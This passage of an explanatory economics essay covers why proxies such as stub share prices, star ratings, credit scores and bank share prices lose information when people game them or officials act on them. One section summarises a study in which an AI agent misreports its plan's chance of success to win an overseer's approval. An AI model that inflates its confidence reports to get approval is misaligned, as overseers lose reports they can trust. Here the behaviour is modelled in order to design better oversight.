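Doubt about the spin-off has to explain the rest. 3Com's board was free to cancel it, and Cherkes and colleagues cite a study of 84 negative stubs in which the prices never converged in 30 percent of cases. But to match how the two shares moved together on the first day, they assume the spin-off was equally likely to happen at any time from about five months to more than eight years later, even though the plan had a nine-month deadline.

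Another problem is that someone must always hold the shares without lending them. If a company issues 100 shares, exactly 100 end up with owners who collect no fee, however often people lend and resell them. In Palm's case, those owners could have got their shares more cheaply by buying 3Com. Cherkes and colleagues call this the one remaining puzzle. They suggest that such owners may have feared that 3Com would cancel the spin-off and then waste Palm's profits. They calculate that, at the prices of 21 March, buying Palm directly was rational for an investor who saw a 30 percent chance of cancellation, expected cancellation to destroy 57 percent of the value of owning Palm through 3Com, and valued the stub at $4.

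The same formula gives a less plausible answer for the first day. An investor who thought Palm was worth its closing price of $95.06 would have had to put the chance of cancellation at at least about 45 percent, even if cancellation made 3Com's Palm shares worthless.

By mid-March, investors could also use options, an alternative that did not depend on the spin-off. On 17 March, when a Palm share cost $55.25, a combination of options costing $42.62 gave the same payoff as holding the share until November. People who could use options but bought the share and did not lend it therefore paid about $13 too much. Lending fees explain much of the gap after the first weeks, but Lamont and Thaler seem right that some buyers made a mistake.

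Palm's share price was a poor proxy for the value of its business on either account. Multiplying $95.06 by the number of Palm shares values the company at $54 billion. If Lamont and Thaler are right, that figure reflects the opinion of a few enthusiastic buyers. If Cherkes and colleagues are right, it includes lending income that 95 percent of the shares could not earn, so it would misstate the value of the business even if every trader was rational.

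It is less clear how far the lesson extends to other shares. Most large companies' shares are easy to borrow, so the obstacle in Palm's case is rare. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, Lamont points out that investors could easily have bet against technology shares as a whole in March 2000, but hardly anyone did. Many institutions are not allowed to sell short or choose not to.

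There is also evidence that investors can get around the obstacles to arbitrage. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes short sellers with little capital who investigate overvalued companies at considerable expense and publish what they find. If they persuade the existing owners to sell, the price can fall even though the short sellers have too little money to move it themselves.

### Why drift is hard to detect

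For most shares there is no second price to compare, so researchers usually look for patterns in returns that would let an investor profit from pricing errors. This approach runs into what Fama calls the joint-hypothesis problem. Suppose shares with low prices relative to their dividends later earn 3 percent a year more than other shares. Investors may have priced them too low, or they may have rightly required a higher return because the shares are riskier. To decide between these explanations, a researcher needs a theory of how much return investors should require. Any test of market efficiency therefore also tests that theory, and a failed test could mean either that the market is inefficient or that the theory is wrong.

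Summers (1986), in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, assumed this problem away and found that the usual tests would still miss large errors. Suppose the market's error has a standard deviation of close to 30 percent and takes about three years to shrink by half. A high return one month is then slightly more likely to be followed by a low one the next, as part of the error fades. But the correlation between one month's return and the next is only −0.008. With 50 years of monthly data, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.04 in either direction. A researcher would need just over 5,000 years of data to have an even chance of detecting the error.

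Speculators face the same difficulty. In Summers's example, an investor who knew that the market was 28 percent too low could expect an extra return of about 0.6 percent in the next month, while monthly returns typically vary by 6 percent. A quick response to news also doesn't show that prices are right. A stock price that is 30 percent too high can promptly rise by the correct amount after good earnings news and still be about 30 percent too high.

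Robert Stambaugh, who commented on Summers's paper, said that such errors should be easier to see over longer periods, because a share price that has risen too far has to come back down. Fama reviews the attempts to find this pattern. In data from 1926 to 1985, returns over three to five years tended to reverse, with correlations of −0.25 to −0.4, but the strong reversal disappeared when the researchers left out the years before 1941. Even a clear reversal would not have shown that prices had been wrong, because prices also fall and later recover when investors temporarily become more cautious and require higher returns. Fama thinks it will probably remain impossible to say precisely how efficient markets are.

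Black suggested a looser standard, that a market is efficient if its price is between half and twice value. He admitted that the factor of 2 was arbitrary and guessed that almost all markets meet the standard at least 90 percent of the time. His view is closer to Summers's than it sounds, because if the errors in Summers's example follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they stay within Black's limits almost 99 percent of the time.

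Market prices with errors this large are still useful for some comparisons. By Black's standard, a company with a market value of $100 billion is certainly worth more than one with a market value of $1 billion. But a company with a market value of $30 billion could be worth less than one with a market value of $10 billion, because the first might be worth as little as $15 billion and the second as much as $20 billion. An observer can be sure which company is worth more only if one's market value is at least four times the other's.

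### Bubbles in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid these difficulties by creating an asset and telling everyone what it will pay. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams did this in a study published in 1988. In a typical session, people traded shares with one another over 15 periods. After each period, every share paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, an average of 24 cents, and after the last period it was worthless. A share's fundamental value was therefore 15 × 24 cents = $3.60 at the start and fell by 24 cents each period. The traders knew all this and kept the money they made.

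Smith, Suchanek and Williams found a bubble followed by a crash in 14 of 22 experiments. Prices often began below value, rose well above it in the middle of the session and collapsed towards the end. Aversion to risk cannot explain the high prices, since people who dislike risk should pay less than the expected dividends. Hidden information cannot explain them either, because there was none. Bubbles were less common among traders who had taken part before, but some still occurred.

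Later experiments tested possible causes. Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott banned resale in some of their markets, so nobody could buy a share hoping to sell it to someone more optimistic. Some people still paid more than the remaining dividends could justify, which suggests confusion and not only speculation. When Ernan Haruvy and Noussair let traders sell short, prices fell but did not settle at fundamental value, and with enough short selling they dropped below it. This suggests that making short selling easy is not enough to keep prices at fundamental value.

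Other results suggest that the original design exaggerates the problem. Most people are not used to an asset that loses value on a fixed schedule, and Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl found that bubbles shrank markedly when they described the asset as stock in a gold mine that was running out. Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore found that bubbles largely disappeared even when only a third of the traders had experience. But Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Smith brought bubbles back among experienced traders by giving them more cash and making dividends more variable, which suggests that experience with one market does not fully carry over to a changed one.

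In these experiments, anyone could tell that the high price was wrong because the experimenters had announced the value. Investors don't have that information when a real market crashes. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported that December. Investors may have corrected an earlier mistake, or they may have overreacted.

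Both prices could also have been reasonable when investors set them. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centers, all of which affect future profits. Small changes in such expectations can cause a large fall in price. The $100 share with a $5 dividend would fall to $75 if investors lowered the growth they expect from 2 percent a year to about 0.3 percent, or raised the return they require from 7 percent to about 8.7 percent.

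## Why honest ratings lose information over time

Some reviews are fake or paid for, but ratings can mislead even when every rater is a real customer with nothing to gain. A hotel's undeserved 4.7-star rating lasts until enough later guests rate it differently, because nobody can bet against it the way an investor can try to bet against an overpriced share.

### What an average rating measures

A product's average rating measures the satisfaction of people who bought it and chose to rate it. They judged it against its price and their expectations. Each of these conditions can make the average a less accurate measure of quality.

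People tend to buy what they already expect to like. Most people who watch a horror film enjoy horror films, so its rating is a poor guide for anyone else. Buyers with strong feelings are also more likely to write a review than those who found the product acceptable. *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) cites research by Nan Hu and colleagues that attributes the usual pattern of online product ratings, with many fives, some ones and few in between, to these two kinds of selection.

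Ratings can rank two restaurants in the wrong order when some guests are more likely to write reviews than others. Suppose delighted guests would give 5 stars, and 20 percent of them write reviews. Contented guests would give 3 stars, and 5 percent write reviews. Angry guests would give 1 star, and 30 percent write reviews. Restaurant A delights 50 of its 100 guests, contents 40 and angers 10, so it would average 3.8 stars if every guest wrote a review. Restaurant B delights 20 of its 100 guests and contents 80, so it would average 3.4. But A's 15 actual reviews average 3.9 stars, and B's 8 average 4.0.

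Meister and Reinholtz (2022), in *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable*, tested the effect of expectations by paying people online to count zeros in grids. Two versions of the task took the same effort and had a 90 percent chance of paying 5 cents per correct answer. The other 10 percent of the time, the better version paid 25 cents and the worse one paid 4 cents. People who did the better version gave it 3.73 stars on average, while those who did the worse one gave it 4.44, presumably because most of the first group had just missed out on 25 cents.

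New participants then chose between the two tasks. Of those who saw only the pay, 4 percent picked the worse task, compared with 92 percent of those who saw only the stars and 15 percent of those who saw both. Meister and Reinholtz designed the tasks to produce a large effect, so these figures don't measure how often shoppers choose the worse product on Amazon. But the same mistake can happen with any product whose advertising raises expectations.

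### How well user ratings agree with expert tests

*Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organization that tests products. The product with the higher user rating in a pair did better in the tests only 57 percent of the time, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), while a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. If both scores follow bell curves, 57 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, compared with 0.71 in the earlier example where a score was half value and half noise.

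User ratings also did not predict resale prices. They were higher for expensive products and premium brands than for other products with the same test scores. A high price or a famous name can apparently make buyers think better of what they bought, although paying more may also lead them to expect more.

Köcher and Köcher found a similarly poor match between user ratings and laboratory tests in *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (2018), so the dispute is mostly about what the mismatch means. Winer and Fader argue in *Objective vs. Online Ratings* (2016) that a low correlation is unsurprising, partly because consumers differ so much, and that people decide better when their sources of information are uncorrelated. A coin toss is also uncorrelated with laboratory tests, so the second point holds only if user ratings contain useful information of their own, as they may well do for things like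 comfort.

Another critic, Simonson, questioned whether objective performance matters at all. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein reply in *Star wars* (2016) that it does. This is hard to dispute for many of the products they studied, which included car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms. Few owners learn how these products perform in an emergency, so user ratings probably never measured that performance. Finding out whether ratings have become less informative requires following the same market for years.

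### Rising scores on a labor market

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) tracked ratings in a large online market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and design. Employers rate workers from 1 to 5 stars after each contract. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33 to 85 percent. Filippas and colleagues say the rise in perfect scores took six years, although the two percentages come from the start and end of the whole sample.

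At first, a perfect score placed a contract in the top third, but by the end it placed it only in the top 85 percent. Average ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues could get data, including one for home rentals.

Scores may have risen because workers improved or because the platform became better at matching them with employers. Or raters may have lowered their standards, which is called rating inflation. To tell these explanations apart, Filippas and colleagues needed a second measure of employers' satisfaction that was less prone to inflation.

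In April 2013, an online labor platform that already collected public star ratings began asking employers privately whether they would hire the worker again. It told them that neither the worker nor future employers would see the answer. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", whereas fewer than 4 percent gave 3 stars or less in public. Of the employers who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4 percent publicly gave 4 stars or more. Almost no employers gave a favorable private answer and a low public rating. In June 2014 the platform switched to a private score from 0 to 10. Over the following months the average private score fell, while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly.

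Ratings rose fastest in 2007, long before private feedback began, so Filippas and colleagues also used the wording of reviews. They trained a model only on reviews from the earliest quarter to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The actual average rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. Changes in what employers wrote did not account for the other 0.61 stars, or 68 percent of the rise. When the model was trained on a larger sample from later years, the figure was 57 percent.

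They also collected 7,300 pairs of identical sentences from reviews written in 2008 and 2015. On average, the same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about 52 percent of the rise in ratings between those years.

Filippas and colleagues regard these estimates as lower bounds, because praise can inflate too. One employer called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the method can also overstate inflation. Words reveal satisfaction imperfectly, so a model that predicts stars from words will make predictions that stay too close to the average. If the text captures half of the variation in satisfaction, a real improvement of 0.4 stars would raise the prediction by only 0.2, and the method would wrongly attribute the other 0.2 to lower standards. Filippas and colleagues looked for selection bias in the text measure and found none. Still,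 the exact percentages are less certain than the existence of inflation, which the private scores support independently.

### Why low ratings become rare

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise as a chain of reasonable decisions:

1. A low rating harms the worker, because other employers use ratings to decide whom to hire.
2. Some of the harm comes back to the employer who gives it. The worker may complain or refuse further work, or the employer may feel guilty. In a survey by the platform, 20 percent of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.
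3. Some disappointed employers therefore give 4 stars where they would once have given 2.
4. As low scores become rare, other employers start to treat 4 stars as a warning. Giving 4 stars now does the kind of harm that 2 stars used to do, so employers hesitate to give that as well.

In early 2007, a 4-star rating was above the platform's average, but by 2016 it was 0.85 stars below. An employer who inflates a rating spares one worker a low score but harms later employers, who learn less from a profile, and excellent workers, who can no longer stand out. Much like the seller who brings a good car to Akerlof's used-car market, an honest rater improves the statistic mainly for others.

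Filippas and colleagues also present a formal model, in which ratings are either good or bad. An employer who receives bad work reports it only if the satisfaction of telling the truth outweighs the share the employer feels of the worker's loss from a bad rating. Suppose a job is worth $100 if it succeeds, and half of the workers succeed 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent. If all employers are honest, a worker with a good rating has a 64 percent chance of being one of the better workers and earns about $76 on the next job. A worker with a bad rating has a 17 percent chance and earns about $57. If nobody reports bad work, every worker has a good rating, so employers can't use ratings to identify the better workers, and every worker earns $70.

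In this model, the penalty for a bad rating shrinks from about $19 to $13 as honesty declines, because a good rating is worth less. That helps explain why the rise in scores slowed after the first years. But the model has only two ratings, so it cannot represent 4 stars changing from a good rating to a bad one, and only the verbal argument supports that step.

The explanation also implies that ratings should inflate less when a bad rating hurts no particular person. Filippas and colleagues point out that film and product ratings are lower and more spread out, and on some sites have fallen over time. They also cite a study of a travel site where fewer guests left bad reviews once hotels began replying, although the hotels had not improved.

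### When the platform published the private scores

In March 2015 the platform announced that it would use the private scores to calculate a new public score on each worker's profile, which let Filippas and colleagues test their explanation. The platform updated this score only after five new ratings, so that workers could not tell who had given which rating.

Private scores began to rise at once, but the wording of the reviews hardly changed. The average gap between actual scores and those predicted from the text grew by about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. Better work would probably have improved the written reviews too, so employers seem to have lowered their standards. Filippas and colleagues suspect that employers did so more out of guilt than fear of retaliation, since workers could not tell who had criticized them.

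The change was small at first, but the gap kept widening by about 0.011 points a month. At that rate, the average would reach the maximum score in about seven years. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from little more than a year of data, and because public ratings had risen more slowly as they approached the top of the scale.

The 2019 working paper version of *Reputation Inflation* concluded that reputation systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". A revised draft (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) said instead that they "become less informative in the long-run". The milder wording fits the evidence better, since a score can lose much of its information without becoming useless. The working paper also attributed more than 50 percent of the rise in scores to inflation, whereas the abstract of the published article (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) attributes "much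 of" the rise to inflation.

Buyers still pay attention to reputations. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) analyzed 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards, whose value depends on their condition. Sellers with better reputations could charge more when they vouched for a card's condition themselves, but not when an independent company had certified it. The measure of reputation combined the percentage of positive feedback with a score that reflects how much feedback a seller has accumulated. That score can still distinguish sellers when nearly all of them have close to 100 percent positive feedback.

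### The platform's interest in high ratings

A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may not want to discourage purchases from bad sellers. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a platform that labels sellers "good" or "bad" and decides how accurate the labels are. Bad sellers take the money and deliver nothing. Sellers gradually imitate whichever type earns more. Buyers know how accurate the labels are and buy only when they expect to gain.

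Suppose a good seller and the buyer each gain 0.8 from a sale, while a bad seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. The commission is 0.2, and the platform labels 90 percent of good sellers correctly. If it labels 20 percent of bad sellers "good", then in the model 91 percent of sellers are good and 100 visits lead to about 91.8 sales. If it labels 50 percent of bad sellers "good", the share of good sellers falls to 86 percent, but sales rise to 92.2. The platform's revenue rises by about half a percent, while buyers' average gain falls by 13 percent.

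If the platform mislabeled more than about two thirds of bad sellers in this example, honest sellers would no longer earn more than dishonest ones when buyers became cautious, and trade would collapse. The platform's incentive to mislabel also weakens if it can set its own commission, because good sellers have thinner margins and need accurate labels to stay in business when the fee is high.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model shows that a platform can profit from rating inflation, but the labor market's experiment with private feedback suggests that platforms also try to reduce it. The model leaves out how a seller's record builds up over time, which creates a separate problem.

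### Why good reputations fade

Even if raters and the platform are honest, a seller with an excellent record may have less and less reason to take care. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived seller who serves a series of one-time customers. Customers think they may be facing a committed seller, who always takes care, or an ordinary one, who does so only when it is profitable. They see the results of past sales, which depend partly on luck, but not how much care the seller took.

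An ordinary seller can profit for a while from a reputation for being committed to taking care. Cripps and colleagues prove that this reputation cannot last if the seller would gain from cutting corners on a customer who expects care. In the long run, customers learn with probability 1 whether the seller is committed or ordinary.

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 90 percent of the time if the cook takes care and 70 percent of the time otherwise, and customers believe that the cook either always takes care or never does. After one bad meal, a customer who was 50 percent sure that the cook always takes care becomes 25 percent sure, while a customer who was 99 percent sure is still 97 percent sure. One careless evening therefore barely harms a well-regarded restaurant's reputation, but after many such evenings customers can tell from the number of bad meals that the cook is careless.

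An ordinary cook cannot avoid this by always taking care. If customers expected constant care, they would blame every bad meal on bad luck and would not change their opinion of the cook, so the cook would have no reason to take care.

Unlike inflation, this process leaves customers with an accurate opinion of the seller. But the seller loses the incentive to behave well, so early ratings are no longer a useful guide to later conduct. The theorem requires that customers observe conduct imperfectly and that the seller's type never changes, and it does not establish how long the process takes. If new owners might take over at any time, customers have reason to keep watching, and a reputation can continue to matter.

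A platform can achieve something similar by giving more weight to recent ratings. The labor market displayed a worker's score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score. A single 1-star rating lowers an average of 4.9 by only 0.02 if the worker already has 200 ratings, but by 0.35 if the worker has 10.

### Better scales and stricter raters

Averaging only recent ratings gives workers a reason to keep performing well, but it does not make employers more candid. Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested whether a different scale would, using a 90-day trial on the same labor market in 2018. The platform added an optional private question to the feedback form and randomly varied the answers employers could choose from. Some employers rated the worker from 0 to 5. Others picked a description from a worded scale, such as one running from "Worst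 Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired". The worded scales had three positive answers but only two negative ones, so employers could distinguish good from excellent without insulting anyone.

Fives made up 80.6 percent of ratings on the numeric scale, while the top answer made up at most 35.8 percent on the worded scales. Workers who got the top worded rating, "best they had hired," were 1.56 times as likely as average to get another contract from the same client, compared with 1.18 times for workers with a numeric 5. Numeric ratings were still useful for identifying failures, since clients almost never rehired anyone they had rated below 5. The worded scale mainly added information about who was excellent. Even so, clients rated more than 80 percent of workers above average.

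The worded ratings did not noticeably inflate during the trial, whereas the average on the platform's numeric scale rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars within three months of its introduction in 2007. But Garg and Johari found that worded ratings rose slowly among clients who gave many of them, and the rise could reach a full point after 100 ratings. A larger concern is that the answers were private, because the platform's earlier private scores began to inflate when it published them. The trial could not show whether worded ratings would also inflate if published.

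Getting more customers to respond addresses selection bias. Garg and Johari cite an Airbnb experiment in which inducing more guests to leave reviews brought in more negative ones, which suggests that disappointed guests often don't leave a review. Hiding ratings until both sides have submitted them seems to help less. According to Filippas and colleagues, this reduced the share of 5-star reviews on Airbnb by only 1.5 percentage points.

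Rating sites could also give more weight to strict raters. Stoikov and colleagues compared Yelp users whose ratings averaged below 3.38 with those whose ratings averaged above 4.33. For each of 3,146 popular restaurants, they repeatedly drew 20 raters of one kind and used their scores to predict the restaurant's overall Yelp rating. Strict raters were better at identifying the restaurants with the highest ratings, which makes sense because they used the whole scale while generous raters mostly gave fives.

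Stoikov and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so their result shows only that a few strict raters can predict the crowd's judgment, including any bias in it. A platform that announced it relied on strict raters would also give people a reason to be harsh. It could instead compare each rating with the rater's own average, so that 4 stars from someone who usually gives 3 would count as praise. But that would not recover any information from a customer who gives everyone 5 stars.

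## How relying on a proxy changes it

Ratings can lose information even when nobody tries to mislead. But the people and firms being scored also have a strong reason to manipulate their scores, because a higher score can bring them a loan, a job or a high place in search results. The damage depends less on how much manipulation there is than on who does it.

### Equal and unequal gaming

In the earlier example, a score was the sum of true value and an independent error, each with a variance of 1, and its correlation with value was 0.71. Suppose a high score now brings a reward, and everyone finds a way to add exactly 3 points without becoming any better. The effort is wasted, but the score is as informative as before, because a bias that affects everyone equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

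Usually some people game the score more than others. If the points they add have a variance of 2 and are unrelated to value, the variance of scores rises from 2 to 4, and the correlation with value falls to 1/√4, or 0.5. Of two people drawn at random, the one with the higher score is now the better one two times out of three, down from three out of four. The score's correlation with the amount of gaming is now 0.71, the same as its correlation with value used to be.

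*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in two ways. Each person has a natural action, which is what that person would do if nobody rewarded the score, and a gaming ability, which is how easily the person can push the score above that level. An observer who sees a high score can't tell which of the two produced it. As the stakes rise, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

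In a simple version, the score equals the natural action plus s times gaming ability, where s grows with the stakes. If the two traits are unrelated and vary equally across people, the correlations are as follows.

| s | Correlation of score with natural action | Correlation of score with gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

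People who use the same score can therefore harm one another. Suppose lenders rely on a credit score, and landlords and insurers then start checking it too. Borrowers now have more reason to make their records look good. If s doubles from 1 to 2, the score's correlation with what the lenders want to know drops from 0.71 to 0.45, even though the lenders have changed nothing. Sharing the score makes it less informative for them, although sharing information usually seems harmless to those who already have it.

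### Giving manipulable data less weight

A lender in this position can still choose how strongly to react to the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out the best choice in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Suppose a bank wants each borrower's credit limit to match the borrower's reliability, with both measured as distances from the average. It sets the limit to the score times a weight, w. Borrowers game the score more when it has more effect on their limit, so the score equals reliability plus w times gaming ability. Reliability and gaming ability are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1.

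Before the bank uses the score, nobody games it, and the weight that best fits the data is 1. Once the bank adopts that weight, gaming accounts for half of the variation in scores, and the best weight for the new data is 0.5. At that lower weight, borrowers have less to gain from gaming and do less of it, so the best weight for the next round of data is 0.8. If the bank keeps updating, the weight moves to 0.61, then 0.73, and settles at about 0.68. This is a fixed point, meaning that the weight is the best one for the data it produces.

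It is not the best weight overall. The bank's average squared error is

error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term comes from giving too little weight to real differences in reliability, and the second comes from gaming that still affects the limits. At a weight of 1 the error is 1, which is no better than ignoring the score and giving everybody the average limit. The error is 0.317 at a weight of 0.68 and reaches its minimum of 0.289, about 9 percent lower, at a weight of 0.59.

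A bank at the fixed point gains by giving the score slightly less weight. Because 0.68 is already the best weight for the existing data, a small reduction barely worsens the bank's results on that data, and it discourages enough gaming to more than make up for the loss.

At a weight of 0.59, borrowers game less and the score becomes more informative, so the best weight for the new data is 0.74. To keep the weight at 0.59, the bank must knowingly give reliable borrowers lower limits than its own data justify. Switching to 0.74 after borrowers had acted would reduce its error to 0.258. But borrowers who expected the switch would game more, and the bank's weight would move back towards 0.68.

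Competition makes the promise harder to keep, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage against banks that use it fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction for competitive markets, and suggest that admissions tests may become less accurate guides as colleges compete harder for students. A dominant search engine or marketplace can commit more easily. Without a dominant firm, lowering the weight would require a government or collusion.

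The gain can be much larger than 9 percent when the best gamers are the worst candidates. Frankel and Kartik show that in extreme cases of this kind, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best policy is almost perfect. Their result also bears on how to combine several measures. If borrowers can easily change how much of their available credit they use but can't change how long they have had credit, a credit score should give more weight to the length of the history than past data alone would suggest.

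### Pass marks and retraining

Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name "strategic classification", a term from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. A decision-maker publishes a rule for sorting people into classes, and people then spend effort or money changing their data to be put in the better class.

Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true score is at least 60, and every applicant can easily add up to 10 points. If the lender sets the pass mark at 60, everyone with a true score of at least 50 can get a loan. If it sets the mark at 70, only applicants who deserve a loan can get one, but those with true scores between 60 and 70 have to add points to qualify. If only half of the applicants know how to add points, no pass mark correctly sorts all of them. At 60 the lender approves some applicants who should fail, at 70 it rejects some honest applicants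 who should pass, and in between it does some of both. Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg have proposed making such decisions partly random, which can reduce the reward for adding a few points.

Performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers any prediction that changes what it predicts, even when nobody is gaming it. For example, if a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts a default, the higher payments may cause the default. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data it brings about, from an optimal model, which does best once everyone's response is taken into account. In the credit example, the stable weight is 0.68 and the optimal weight is 0.59. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people react weakly enough and the prediction problem is well behaved.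 A stable model can still be far from the best available, so a company may be wrong to conclude that it has dealt with gaming because its model has settled down.

A recent result applies the raised pass mark to people or machines that report their own forecasts. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an AI agent that must state how likely its plan is to succeed before it gets permission to act. A scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, and the agent would do best by reporting what it believes if nothing else were at stake, but it also gains from having the plan approved.

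In one example, an agent that exaggerates loses the square of the difference between its report and its belief, and it gains 0.09 if its plan is approved. The overseer wants to approve plans with at least a 0.4 chance of success. If it approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent that believes its chance is only 0.1 can report 0.4 without losing more than it gains, since 0.3 squared is 0.09. If the overseer raises the threshold to 0.7, only agents that believe their chance is at least 0.4 can reach it without losing more than they gain. Agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 then report 0.7 and the rest report honestly, so every approval decision is correct even though many of the reports are false.

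Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, as long as approval is not too valuable, the best approval rule for the overseer always makes some agents misreport. They also prove that a suitably raised approval threshold still sorts the agents perfectly, for any distribution of beliefs and any scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty.

The overseer, however, needs to know how much agents value approval, and the model assumes they all value it equally. Agents who value it at 0.16 will clear the bar of 0.7 with beliefs as low as 0.3. If approval is worth more than 0.36, even a bar of 1 lets in some agents with beliefs below 0.4. Anyone who needs the forecast itself, say to decide how much money to set aside for failures, will see a report of 0.7 from an agent that believes 0.45.

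### Prices that anticipate a rescue

A share price can become less informative even when nobody games it, because traders try to foresee what officials will do. Officials watch prices. An official report on the US bailouts, cited in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015), described how Citigroup's shares fell from about $13.99 to $3.05 in less than three weeks in November 2008, before the government gave the bank extraordinary assistance.

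Suppose a bank is worth $100 a share if its loans are sound and $40 if they aren't. Traders know whether the loans are sound, but the regulator doesn't. A rescue would add $60 a share to an unsound bank and nothing to a sound one. The regulator announces that it will rescue the bank if the share price falls below $70.

Suppose a regulator will rescue a bank if its share price falls below $70. If the bank is sound, its shares trade at $100 and there is no rescue. If it is unsound, any price below $70 brings a rescue that makes the shares worth $100, so nobody should sell for less. At $70 or more there is no rescue and the shares are worth $40, so nobody should buy. No price for the unsound bank is therefore consistent with the rule. The regulator's plan to act on the information in the price removes the low price that would have triggered the rescue.

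Bond, Goldstein and Prescott analyze the general problem in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2009). They interpret the absence of a consistent price as a breakdown in trading, where dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money at any price. A company's board faces the same difficulty when it uses the share price to judge its chief executive. A middling price may mean that the executive is mediocre, or that the executive is terrible and traders expect the board to find a better one.

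When banks vary in soundness by many degrees, even a smaller rescue makes share prices ambiguous. Suppose the regulator wants to rescue every bank worth less than $60 a share, and a rescue adds $20. A bank worth $50 then trades at $70, the same price as a bank worth $70 on its own. A regulator can tell the two apart if its own estimates are always within $10 of the truth, but sometimes can't if they are less accurate. Bond and colleagues conclude that supervisors need good information of their own to make use of share prices, which are therefore a poor substitute for bank inspections.

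A regulator whose information is only just good enough may still rescue banks that don't need it. If traders expect it to rescue some banks that are slightly too strong to need help, those banks' share prices rise to match those of slightly weaker banks. The regulator then has more trouble telling them apart and rescues some of the stronger banks too, as the traders expected.

Other prices can help, so a regulator might set up a market in contracts that pay out if it intervenes. If the bank's shares trade at $70 and the contract trades close to its full payout, the bank is probably the weak one. The problem also goes away when intervention lowers the share price. If the regulator closes weak banks and sells their assets cheaply, a weak bank's shares fall even further below a sound bank's.

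A regulator that can commit to a rule in advance can also solve the $100 bank puzzle. Suppose it promises to rescue the bank for certain if the price is below $94, with 90 percent probability if the price is from $94 to just under $100, and never if the price is $100 or more. Traders who care only about the average payoff will price the unsound bank at $40 + 0.9 × $60 = $94, which identifies it as unsound. The regulator must then let the bank fail one time in ten because, as with the credit limits, it gets the information only by promising not to make full use of it.

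### When official use makes prices less informative

These examples assume that traders know everything about the bank. In practice each trader knows only a little, and the price is informative only if traders are willing to bet on what they know. In *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, Bond and Goldstein (2011) study how the government's use of prices affects that willingness. The effect depends on whether the government softens bad news, for example by supporting weak banks, or amplifies it by, say, closing them.

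Suppose officials use their own information to offset a fifth of any change in a bank's fortunes. The bank's shares then move less, so a trader's private knowledge is worth 20 percent less per share. But the variance of the share's value, which is what a cautious trader worries about, falls by 36 percent. The trader therefore bets about 25 percent more on the same news (0.8/0.64 = 1.25), and the price becomes more informative. This calculation ignores errors in the officials' information, which add some risk back.

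If the officials act only on the price, this benefit disappears. Traders can see the price too, so they know what the officials will do, and the policy no longer protects them against anything they are uncertain about. Prices are then less informative than if officials had relied on their own judgment. The effect reverses when the government amplifies bad news. In that case, officials add to traders' risk by acting on private information, so following the price instead reduces that risk and encourages traders to bet more.

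A government that supports weak banks should commit to relying on prices somewhat less than seems best at the time, while one that closes weak banks should commit to relying on them somewhat more. The first half of this advice is close to Frankel and Kartik's, for the same reason. The commitment is hard to enforce because outsiders can't check how much weight officials give to a price. Bond and Goldstein suggest appointing an official who is overconfident about the government's own information.

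The finding about support holds for mild interventions. In the underlying calculations, it holds whenever the government offsets no more than 30 percent of a change in a bank's fortunes, and often when it offsets much more. Full rescues like the one in the earlier example are much larger.

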